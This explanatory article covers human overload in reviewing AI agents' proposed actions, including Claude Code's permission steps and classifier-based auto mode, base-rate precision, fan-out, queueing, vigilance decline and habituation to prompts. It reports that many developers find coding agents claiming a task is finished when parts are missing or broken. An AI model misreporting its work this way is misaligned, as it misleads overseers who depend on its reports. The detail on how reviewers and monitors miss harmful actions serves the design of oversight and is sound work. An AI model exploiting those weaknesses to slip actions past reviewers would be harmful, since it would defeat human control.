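# Human overload in reviewing automated proposals, and how clustering, thresholds and delegation reduce it

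## The approval queue and its two kinds of error

Human overload in reviewing automated proposals occurs when automated systems propose actions faster than the people responsible for them can judge them. A program may recommend a drug dose, raise an alarm about a network intrusion or ask permission to delete a file, and each time someone has to decide whether the action should go ahead. Hospitals, control rooms and cockpits had this problem long before modern AI, but AI agents have made it more common. These agents use a language model to plan a step, carry it out with software tools, read the result and repeat the cycle, sometimes for hours.

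A *proposal* is an action, decision or recommendation that an automated system puts forward before it takes effect. The *principal* is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that answers for what it does. The *reviewer* is the human who approves or rejects proposals, either the principal or someone acting for the principal. An *approval gate* is a point where a proposal waits until someone or something approves it. A queue forms when proposals arrive at the gate faster than they leave. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by an Australian government department, lists agents outpacing human review among its risk factors and calls the resulting failure "oversight saturation".

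The difficulty goes back to industrial process control. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that a plant installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. If the computer decides faster than a person can and uses more variables, the person cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend this argument to AI agents and add that the overseer is often also the user, who is pursuing their own goal while supervising.

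### One proposal at the gate

Claude Code, for example, is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their machine. Suppose it has changed some code and next needs to run the project's tests with the command `npm test`. In Manual mode, the software stops and shows a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, the prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command and a question about whether to proceed. The programmer can approve the command, approve it and skip future prompts for commands of this form, approve it and switch to automatic review, or reject it.

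After a plain yes, the command runs. If the programmer says no and types a reason, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. Without a reason, it normally stops. The "don't ask again" answer saves a standing rule that lets every later `npm test` in that code repository run without a prompt, including in future sessions. That one answer therefore approves an unknown number of proposals that nobody has seen yet.

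The prompt appears only if nothing earlier has settled the matter. For developers who build their own agents on the same software, Anthropic sets out six steps:

1. Hooks, which are small programs that the developer supplies, can block the request outright.
2. Deny rules block whatever matches them.
3. Ask rules send whatever matches them straight to the last step.
4. The permission mode, a general setting for the session, may approve the request.
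5. Allow rules approve whatever matches them.
6. Anything still undecided goes to a function that the developer writes, which can put the question to a person.

In the `npm test` case, no rule matches and Manual mode approves nothing by itself, so the request goes to the programmer. Sending a proposal to a human instead of letting it proceed automatically is called *escalation*. Because of the order of the steps, a rule that denies every command for a cloud service also blocks the harmless command that lists files there, even if a narrower rule allows it.

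Most Claude Code sessions no longer begin in manual mode. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on several plans would start with a classifier, a second model that reviews actions in the programmer's place. By November, Anthropic had extended this default to interactive sessions on every plan. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the human for approvals.

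### Before, during or after

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the field's usual terms for three ways a person can supervise an agent. A reviewer *in the loop* approves each decision before it takes effect. A reviewer *on the loop* watches the agent run and intervenes on exceptions. A reviewer *over the loop* sets objectives and audits the results afterwards. Approval in advance gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when volume rises. Monitoring keeps the work moving but depends on somebody staying alert. Auditing can handle almost any volume, though the reviewer may be late to discover harm to a particular person or file.

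A programmer using Claude Code can answer each prompt, watch the agent work and interrupt it, or let it edit freely and read the changes at the end.

Whether a position is good enough depends largely on whether the action can be undone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that an agent that asks only after committing an irreversible action can only notify the user, who no longer has control over it. The same work warns that asking early is not enough by itself, because a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of its commands. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also calls for confirmation before high-impact actions, and suggests suspending only the steps that need the held action's output while independent branches continue.

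Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) put the share at 0.8% in a sample of nearly a million actions by agents on the company's models. The figure is rough, because Anthropic's own model classified the actions and the company could see little of what customers' systems did with them afterward. If it is anywhere near right, a gate that stops only irreversible actions would spare the reviewer more than nine prompts in ten. It would also let through every harmful action that somebody could in principle repair, even if nobody notices in time.

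In practice, people drift from the first position to the second. In the same Anthropic data, new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of the agent's turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow or excessive (17%). Anthropic interprets these changes as a shift in strategy towards active monitoring. That may be so, but much of the interrupting is steering, and the data don't measure how many harmful actions users caught.

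In practice, oversight also starts earlier than the three positions suggest. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, and found that they restricted agents in advance and planned the work with them, as well as monitoring and reviewing it. For long tasks, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats approval of every action as impossible and recommends a mixture of positions, with the human's decision points set by the risk and reversibility of each action.

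### Misses, false alarms and rare harms

A gate can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a harmful proposal that gets through, and a *false alarm* is a harmless proposal that the gate flags or blocks. Overload can also leave proposals with no decision at all. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, count these cases separately as the "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which no analyst gives a verdict. If the gate lets undecided proposals proceed by default, a harmful one becomes a miss. If it makes them wait, a harmless one holds up work much as a false alarm would.

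Two further quantities determine what the reviewer's day looks like. The *base rate* is the share of all proposals that are harmful. *Precision* is the share of flagged proposals that are in fact harmful, or how often a flag is right. People easily confuse precision with the accuracy of the checker, and the two can be very far apart. Let $b$ be the base rate, $d$ the share of harmful proposals that the checker flags, and $f$ the share of harmless proposals that it flags by mistake. Then

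$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

Suppose that 0.01% of proposals are harmful, and that a checker catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million proposals, 100 are harmful and the checker flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The reviewer therefore receives 10,098 flagged proposals, only 99 of which are harmful, so precision is about 1%. Precision is this low because there are about ten thousand harmless proposals for each harmful one, so even a 1% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

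| Base rate | Harmful, per million | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

The argument in this form comes from computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses the same figures for a medical test, 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has, before turning to intrusion alarms. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion must hold its false alarm rate to about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At that false alarm rate, a detector that catches only 70% of intrusions still has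 a precision of 58%. If the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%, even if the detector catches every intrusion. The false alarm rate is therefore the limiting factor, and designers gain less by catching more attacks than by reducing false alarms.

Axelsson expected that a security officer would soon learn to ignore such alarms, even with enough time to investigate them all. The arithmetic does not depend on this conjecture, which Axelsson supported with studies of operators in power stations and similar plants because nobody had yet tested it on intrusion alarms.

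In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed about 115 million network alerts from the security operations centre of an American supercomputing institute between 2018 and 2022. The centre's analysts faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of the alerts were linked to an attack that succeeded. Ndichu and colleagues cite the result as the modern counterpart of Axelsson's argument.

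The 0.01% closely matches the worked example, but it is a share of alerts, which a monitoring tool has already picked out from ordinary traffic. It is therefore that tool's precision, and it becomes the base rate for whoever screens the alerts next. The other alerts were not all mistakes in the usual sense. Yang and colleagues classed 49% as "benign triggers", where the rule worked as intended but the activity had a legitimate explanation, and at least 27% as attacks that failed. An analyst looking for successful break-ins has to sort through both. Even with so many alerts, analysts could not have found 4 of the 11 true attacks in the period from the network alerts alone. These figures come from one centre with an unusually open network, and Yang and colleagues do not expect them to hold everywhere.

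When harmful proposals are rare, the approval rate alone also doesn't distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. If 1% of proposals are harmful, a flawless reviewer would approve 99% of all proposals, and so would a careless one who rejected 1% at random. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. This could well be *approval fatigue*, the decline in scrutiny that follows repeated requests for approval, but careful reviewers could have a similar approval rate if few of the prompts were harmful.

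### A day with 1,000 proposals

An invented example makes the consequences of the two kinds of error easier to compare. An organisation's agents make 1,000 proposals a day, of which 10 are harmful, so the base rate is 1%. That is a hundred times the share in the supercomputing centre's alerts. A careful review takes 4 minutes, and a shift lasts 480 minutes.

Careful review of all 1,000 proposals would take 4,000 minutes, more than eight full shifts with no breaks. One person working carefully gets through 120 in a shift, and a random 120 would include on average 1.2 of the 10 harmful ones. The remaining 880 either proceed unseen, with nearly nine harmful ones among them, or wait, and the backlog grows by 880 every day. If the organisation makes that person read all 1,000 in one shift, each proposal gets under 29 seconds, about an eighth of the time a careful review needs.

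When a checker screens proposals first, the reviewer's workload depends on the checker's accuracy. With the accuracy assumed above (99% of harmful proposals caught, 1% of harmless ones wrongly flagged), it passes on about 20 proposals a day, half of them harmful, and reviewing them carefully takes about 79 minutes. A weaker checker that catches 90% and wrongly flags 10% passes on 108 proposals, which take 432 minutes to review. Of these, 99 are harmless, and the checker misses one harmful proposal a day. If the false alarm rate doubles to 20% and the catch rate stays the same, the flagged proposals alone take 828 minutes. All three results assume that careful reviews are always correct, so they leave out *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself.

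## How many agents one person can supervise

The reviewer in the 1,000-proposal example works through a single stream, regardless of which agent sent each proposal. Someone who runs several agents has a related problem, because each agent works alone for a while and then needs attention, and two or three may need it at the same time. *Fan-out* is the number of agents that one person can supervise effectively at once. The idea comes from robotics, where researchers wanted to know how many machines one operator could direct.

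### The fan-out formula

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) starts from what happens when a user ignores a robot. Its example is a simple robot that drives in a given compass direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Just after an instruction, the robot makes good progress towards its target. The longer the user stays away, the more likely it is to have stopped, so its average effectiveness falls. The *neglect time*, $NT$, is how long the user can leave the robot alone before its effectiveness drops below an acceptable minimum. The *interaction time*, $IT$, is how long the user needs to get it working properly again.

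One cycle therefore lasts $NT + IT$, and the user is busy with that robot for $IT$ of it. The robot takes up a fraction $IT/(NT+IT)$ of the user's time, which Olsen and Goodrich call "robot attention demand". If each robot takes a sixth of a person's time, the person can handle six, so fan-out is the reciprocal:

$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If each agent works for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, one user can supervise 20/4 + 1 = 6 agents, a number called the fan-out. While the user deals with one agent, the other five are working. Attending to those five takes 20 minutes, and by then the first one needs help again.

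Fan-out rises if agents can work alone for longer or if each interaction gets shorter, but Olsen and Goodrich warn that the two are not independent. A robot that accepts goals written in formal logic might run alone for a long time, yet writing the goals could take so much effort that the user gains nothing. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it gets less done. With more robots, the user also has more to remember, which makes every interaction longer.

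Researchers can also measure fan-out directly, by adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. In a simulated search task, Olsen and a colleague found that performance plateaued at about eight robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that they expected the plateau's position to depend heavily on the task. In that paper's own experiments, some tasks had no plateau.

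### Time spent waiting for the supervisor

The formula treats the user as someone who turns to each agent at the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of military drones, added the time $WT$ that an agent spends waiting:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

With the same 20 and 4 minutes, a 4-minute wait cuts fan-out from 6 to 3.5.

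An agent can wait for three reasons. It may have to queue while the person helps another agent. It also waits during the interaction itself, while the person works out what is wrong and what to do about it. Finally, the person may not notice that the agent needs help. Cummings and Mitchell count the second kind of waiting as part of $IT$, so $WT$ includes only the time an agent spends queueing or waiting to be noticed.

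In one simulation, twelve people, most of them serving or trainee officers, each supervised four drones that had to destroy air-defence targets on a schedule. The drones flew themselves. The participants changed the plan when threats or targets changed, and in most versions of the simulation they also gave the orders to arm and fire. Each participant did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

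Three people used each of four versions of the software. The most basic displayed the schedule as a table, and another showed it as a coloured timeline. A third also highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at once and recommended schedule changes. The most automated version used *management by exception*, in which the software armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

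Mean waits were 82 seconds for interaction, 35 seconds for queues and 264 seconds for problems the operator had not noticed. The unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the harder session's waits into the formula, predicted capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software. The smallest drop was for management by exception, where operators only had to veto actions and fix the plan. Operators who received recommendations did worse than expected. They kept rearranging the schedule to remove predicted bottlenecks, lost track of the drones and ended up with long queues.

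The percentages are rough because each version had only three people. They also describe a calculated capacity, since every operator had four drones throughout instead of being given more until performance broke down. The software counted an operator as not having noticed a problem whenever the problem was present and the operator was doing nothing, so some of that time may have been silent thinking. Still, the waits caused by unnoticed problems were so much longer than the waits in the queue that the ranking seems fairly safe, at least for this task.

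### How long the supervisor thinks an agent can run

In *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), Perkins, Johnson and colleagues argue that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can work by itself with how long the human thinks it can. Olsen and Goodrich had already seen that users who distrust a robot step in sooner, which shortens its measured neglect time even though the robot is the same.

To separate the two, Perkins, Sevil and Johnson built a computer game modelled on an escape room (*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed*, 2025). The player sends robots to fetch coloured keys and carry them to locks. During each interaction with a robot, the player estimates how long it will keep working. Afterwards the player sees only a projected path and a countdown, both based on that estimate, and not the robot's actual progress. The robots move at known speeds, so the software can compare the estimate with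 the actual time.

In the validation study by Perkins and colleagues, the two most common older models both predicted more active robots than people achieved. The robot's ability set the upper limit on the number of active robots, or fan-out, and actual fan-out fell further below that limit the more people misjudged the robot's ability.

In the running example, a supervisor who returns after 10 minutes to an agent that could have worked for 20 has a fan-out of 10/4 + 1 = 3.5, the same as with a 4-minute wait. One who returns only after 40 minutes leaves each agent idle for 20 minutes out of every 44. Estimating accurately when an agent will finish could therefore raise fan-out without any improvement in the agent. Returning early can still help if the agent has misunderstood the task, because the supervisor can stop it after 10 minutes of wrong work instead of 20.

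In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) extended the model to commands that address a whole group of robots. These commands were necessary for large teams, but made it harder for the operator to observe and direct any single robot.

### Why waits grow sharply near full load

At the fan-out limit, the supervisor has no spare time. Six agents that each need a sixth of a person's attention bring *utilisation*, the share of working time in which the reviewer is busy, to 100%, but only if they take turns perfectly. If their working and interaction times instead vary at random (following exponential distributions) around the same averages of 20 and 4 minutes, standard queueing theory predicts that an agent waits an average of nearly 6 minutes for the supervisor. About four of the six agents are then working on average, compared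 with five if they took perfect turns.

An approval queue fed by many agents can get much longer, because new proposals keep arriving however many are already waiting. In the simplest model, proposals arrive at random, one reviewer takes them in order, and review times vary at random around a mean $S$. If $\rho$ is utilisation, the mean wait before a review starts is

$$W = S \cdot \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

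For reviews that take 4 minutes on average and a shift of 480 minutes, this gives:

| Utilisation | Reviews per shift | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 4 minutes |
| 70% | 84 | 9 minutes |
| 80% | 96 | 16 minutes |
| 90% | 108 | 36 minutes |
| 95% | 114 | 76 minutes |

Raising utilisation from 70% to 95% adds 30 reviews a day but makes the average wait eight times as long, because the formula's denominator contains $1-\rho$, the fraction of the reviewer's time that is free. Suppose five extra proposals arrive together and need 20 minutes of work. At 70% utilisation, the reviewer has 30% of the time free, so catching up takes a little over an hour. At 95%, it takes 400 minutes, most of a shift, and another group will probably arrive before the reviewer catches up. If every review took exactly 4 minutes, the waits would be half as long but would rise just as steeply. The waits are long-run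 averages, so a reviewer who starts each morning with an empty queue would see shorter waits at the highest loads.

People seem to have trouble well below 100% utilisation. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the running example, a 70% limit leaves 336 minutes of review in a shift, enough for **84 careful reviews a day** instead of 120. On average, 84 proposals picked at random from the 1,000 would include fewer than one of the 10 harmful ones.

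The limit also rules out the weaker checker from that example, because its 108 flagged proposals fit into a shift only at 90% utilisation. To flag only 84 with the same catch rate, the checker would have to lower its false alarm rate from 10% to about 7.6%.

It is uncertain how well the 70% figure applies to approving proposals. Cummings and Mitchell studied operators controlling vehicles in real time, where a late response itself does harm, whereas a reviewer of code changes or invoices can often let an item wait. On the other hand, the figure of 84 does not account for people detecting less as a session goes on. It is better treated as a planning figure than as a measured capacity.

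### Mental fatigue from oversight

Utilisation measures how much time supervision takes, but not how tiring it is. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, *Harvard Business Review*, March 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by a team from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. The survey asked whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Of those who used AI, 14% said yes, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

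Rogelberg (2026) writes in *'AI brain fry' is real* that workers whose AI tasks needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Among people with "brain fry", 34% intended to quit, compared with 25% of the others. According to Isarta's *Brain Fry*, average self-rated productivity on a five-point scale rose from 3.3 with one AI tool to 3.8 with two and 4.1 with three, then fell to 3.7 with four or more. The fatigue went away after a break, and AI use did not predict burnout.

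A survey like this can show that people who do a lot of AI oversight report more strain than people who do little, but not that the oversight caused the strain, because people with the most oversight may also have the most demanding jobs. The main question adds to this problem, since respondents could only say yes if they themselves blamed AI for their fatigue. The word "ever" in the question also covers both one bad afternoon and a daily condition. In addition, the survey counted tools, and someone with one tool may be running five agents in it. The results therefore give reason to think that the minutes in the 70% limit are not all equal, but they don't establish a number of agents or reviews at which people should stop.

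### People running several coding agents

Usage records show that people run fewer coding agents at once than the robot formulas might predict. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, by Jellyfish Research, part of a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, covers 30 days of Claude Code use. At their peak, 84% of users ran one or two sessions at once, and 4.7% ran four or more. Even users with higher peaks spent over 80% of their active time with a single agent.

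METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. One person ran an average of at least 2.32 main agents at a time, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running more agents was associated with larger estimated time savings, but METR couldn't tell whether one caused the other. Some of the extra work may also have had little value.

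Experienced users supervise somewhat more agents. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people at a Microsoft research organisation who regularly ran several sessions. Most worked with two to four at once, most commonly three. One had also handed small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud.

This evidence shows what people did, which may be well below what they could do. Jellyfish Research suspects that attention is the bottleneck, but users with one agent may have had only one task. The METR figures are nearly a year old, and agents that can work alone for longer should raise fan-out if nothing else changes.

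The interviews by Long and colleagues suggest that unnoticed problems are as important here as they were with drones. Developers would return to a session and find it had been waiting for an answer. The researchers built a tool that plans which tasks can run in parallel, keeps a log and displays a dashboard that flags agents that need attention. They gave 16 developers, mostly beginners at parallel work, 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks, once with the tool and once without. With it, the average peak number of agents running at once rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and the developers completed 63% more tasks per minute. Their rating of how well they noticed agents that had finished or needed them rose from 3.6 to 6.2 out of 7. The tool also helped with planning, so the gains can't be attributed to the dashboard alone.

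However, the developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent. The experiment also excluded code review, which takes up much of the interaction time in ordinary work. It therefore measured how many agents people could keep busy, but provides little evidence about how many agents' work they could check.

### Where the robot formulas fit badly

The fan-out models describe identical robots that don't affect one another, but coding agents often work on the same program. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, a 2026 study of 2,124 runs with three coding agents, found that running agents concurrently used more tokens (the units of text a model processes) and that its effect on success varied by task. Causes of failure included conflicts over shared files and failed merges. Most of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed divided their work to avoid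 such conflicts, and one found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another. If each added agent lengthens the interactions with the others, fan-out is lower than the formula predicts from a single agent.

The end of a coding agent's neglect time is also harder to detect than a robot's. A supervisor can see that a robot is stuck behind a tree, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may go on writing plausible code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 41% said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. A dashboard that marks such a session as complete will direct the supervisor to it, but the supervisor still has to find the fault.

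The largest difficulty may be that interaction time depends on neglect time. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which adapts an older theory of supervising machines to coding agents, notes that effort at one stage of a task changes what the developer has to monitor, correct or review later. An agent that works alone for two hours usually leaves more to check than one that works for ten minutes. If checking always takes a fifth as long as the agent's work, fan-out is $NT/(0.2\,NT) + 1 = 6$ whether the agent runs for twenty minutes or a whole day. By this formula, greater autonomy lets one person supervise more agents only if checking time grows more slowly than the time the agents spend working alone.

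In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce, and 58% found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. Yet 83% said that agents had reduced their workload. Both can be true, since agents write the code and developers are left to check it, but part of the reduction could also come from developers checking less.

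Checking less also raises fan-out. If the supervisor in the running example skims each result in 1 minute instead of reviewing it in 4, the formula gives 21 agents instead of 6. Olsen and Goodrich's minimum level of effectiveness should rule out such skimming with robots, because a badly supervised robot soon falls below it, but a carelessly approved proposal may cause no visible drop in effectiveness for weeks. Developers in the survey who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more of their actions without close review. Wu and colleagues found this association in 48 of the 77 combinations of development activity and action type that they tested. A person who runs many agents may therefore be supervising each of them less.

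## What happens to attention in a long approval queue

The planning figure of 84 careful reviews a day is based on the assumptions that review quality doesn't decline over a shift and that a person who looks carefully at a harmful proposal will recognise it. Psychologists have evidence against both. The problem is usually called "fatigue", but that term covers at least three processes. A reviewer may approve a dangerous command because they have been watching for too long, because the prompt looks like the fifty before it, or because dangerous commands almost never come up. The distinction matters in practice because a break may restore a tired reviewer but doesn't change how rarely dangerous commands appear.

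### Vigilance during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more and more submarines as their flights went on, even though they were thoroughly trained and had an obvious motive to find them. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book, detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more gradually after that. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

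Psychologists call the decline in attention over time the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, notes that in Mackworth's experiments a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

In signal detection theory, every event gives the observer some amount of evidence that it is a target. *Sensitivity*, written $d'$, is the distance between the average evidence from targets and the average evidence from everything else, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion* is the amount of evidence at which the observer starts to say yes. A tired observer might detect fewer targets because sensitivity has fallen, which makes targets harder to tell apart from everything else, or because the criterion has risen, so the observer needs more evidence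 before reporting anything. A higher criterion produces more misses but fewer false alarms.

Researchers have disagreed about which of these happens since two teams published opposite conclusions in 1963. In 1995, See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that people in many vigilance tasks make almost no false alarms even at the start. If they become more reluctant to respond, their detections fall but their false alarms barely can, so the formulas show a loss of sensitivity that may not have occurred. McCarley and Yamani used a different method in 2021 and found evidence of lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses in which people failed to respond. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation will cover every task.

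Much of this may not apply to approval prompts. Mackworth's double step was over in a moment, whereas a prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals last like this. The classic result therefore probably applies best to a reviewer on the loop, who watches an agent's actions scroll past and has to notice the one that needs stopping. Running more agents may worsen the decline for that reviewer, because it tends to be steeper when harmless events arrive quickly.

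### Habituation to repeated prompts

Even a well-rested reviewer can stop reading prompts because of *habituation*, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) applies to computer warnings a theory that the brain forms a model of a stimulus at the first encounter and automatically compares later stimuli with it. When they match, the person gives the new stimulus less attention and relies on the stored model. The comparison is unconscious, so a reviewer may believe they have read a prompt they only recognised.

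Vance and colleagues review an experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed people a dialog box repeatedly in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. A year later, the same researchers found that showing a box more often cut the proportion who noticed to about a third.

Attention drops after very few repetitions. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. Some of that drop is efficient, since nobody needs to reread a text they know. But permission prompts combine a familiar layout with a command that may be new each time. Two seconds is long enough to recognise the layout, but perhaps not to notice that a delete command names the wrong folder.

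Alarming content doesn't seem to stop people's responses from weakening with repetition. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) showed 22 people in a brain scanner 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screens, six times each. Activity in visual areas fell steadily over the six showings. The warnings produced a stronger response than the ordinary screens in several regions, including one associated with anticipating bad events, but the response there weakened at a similar rate for both. Participants only had to say whether each image was common in their experience, so the study didn't measure whether they would have obeyed the warnings.

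Vance and colleagues followed people for longer. In a five-day scanning experiment, attention to warnings fell within each session and recovered only partly overnight, so it declined over the week. In a three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their own mobile devices became substantially less likely to heed permission warnings. The decline was much slower for warnings whose appearance kept changing, for example with a red background or a small movement. The theory of a stored model predicts this difference. Tiredness alone would not explain it, since both groups did the same work.

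Habituation can also start outside the approval queue. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which habituation to harmless notifications carried over to security warnings, and notes that this can happen even if people can consciously tell the two apart. A programmer who dismisses update reminders all day may therefore be partly habituated before seeing the first permission prompt.

### Why people miss rare targets

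In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues varied how often the images in a visual search contained a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) lists later studies that found this low-prevalence effect with baggage scans, mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards, including one study of medical professionals in a clinic.

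The organisation with 1,000 proposals a day has a base rate of 1%, the same as in Wolfe's harder condition. If the visual-search figures applied there, reviewers would miss 3 of the 10 harmful proposals even with time to examine everything. The more accurate checker from that example passes on about 20 proposals, half of them harmful, the same proportion as in Wolfe's easier condition. The reviewer would then miss 7% of the harmful ones, or fewer than one a day. Screening would help both by shortening the queue and by making harmful proposals common enough for people to expect them. Reading commands differs from searching images, so the exact figures may well be different.

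Kunar and colleagues attribute the effect to two changes in behaviour. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and require more evidence before reporting a target. Their sensitivity stays about the same.

The stricter criterion may even be a reasonable response to the odds. Let $p$ be the base rate, $C_M$ the cost of a miss and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm. To keep the total cost as low as possible, a reviewer should reject a proposal when

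$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{harmless})} > \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

If half of all proposals are harmful and both errors cost the same, the right-hand side is 1. With a base rate of 1% it is 99, so the evidence must be 99 times as likely to come from a harmful proposal as from a harmless one. Suppose that a reviewer with a sensitivity of 3 judges 10,000 proposals, 100 of them harmful, and that the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds:

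| Criterion | Misses | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the two averages | 7 | 661 | 668 |
| One standard deviation stricter | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Fewest errors in total | 51 | 12 | 63 |
| Approve everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Moving the criterion by one standard deviation roughly reproduces the increase that Wolfe and colleagues found, with no change in the reviewer's ability to recognise harm. A reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible should move it further, which means missing half of the harmful proposals. The midway criterion is best only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true if the miss deletes a production database, but a reviewer who sees hundreds of false alarms and almost no disasters is unlikely to feel the difference.

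*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, participants required more evidence before reporting one. This criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations of participants' scores, a very large effect, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change reliably. Professionals such as radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices. The shift was larger when the conditions differed more in prevalence, so the problem probably doesn't begin at a particular base rate.

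The criterion shift was almost one standard deviation larger in studies that told participants after every trial whether they were right than in studies without feedback, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 1.86. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this is because nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find when targets are rare. Without feedback, people who keep answering "nothing there" may begin to wonder whether they are missing something. In some classification tasks without feedback, people widen their idea of what counts as a target as real targets become rarer. Feedback summaries after a block of trials had no reliable effect, but all the evidence on them came from one publication.

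The studies in these comparisons also differed in other ways, but several direct experiments agree with the comparisons. In one on road hazards, the low-prevalence effect appeared only when participants received feedback. The size of the overall shift is less certain because smaller studies reported larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons.

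Reviewers at an approval gate don't normally learn which of their answers were correct. But they see the agent carry on without incident after nearly every approval, which might have much the same effect as feedback. That feedback would be misleading, because a mistaken approval that does its damage later looks just like a correct one.

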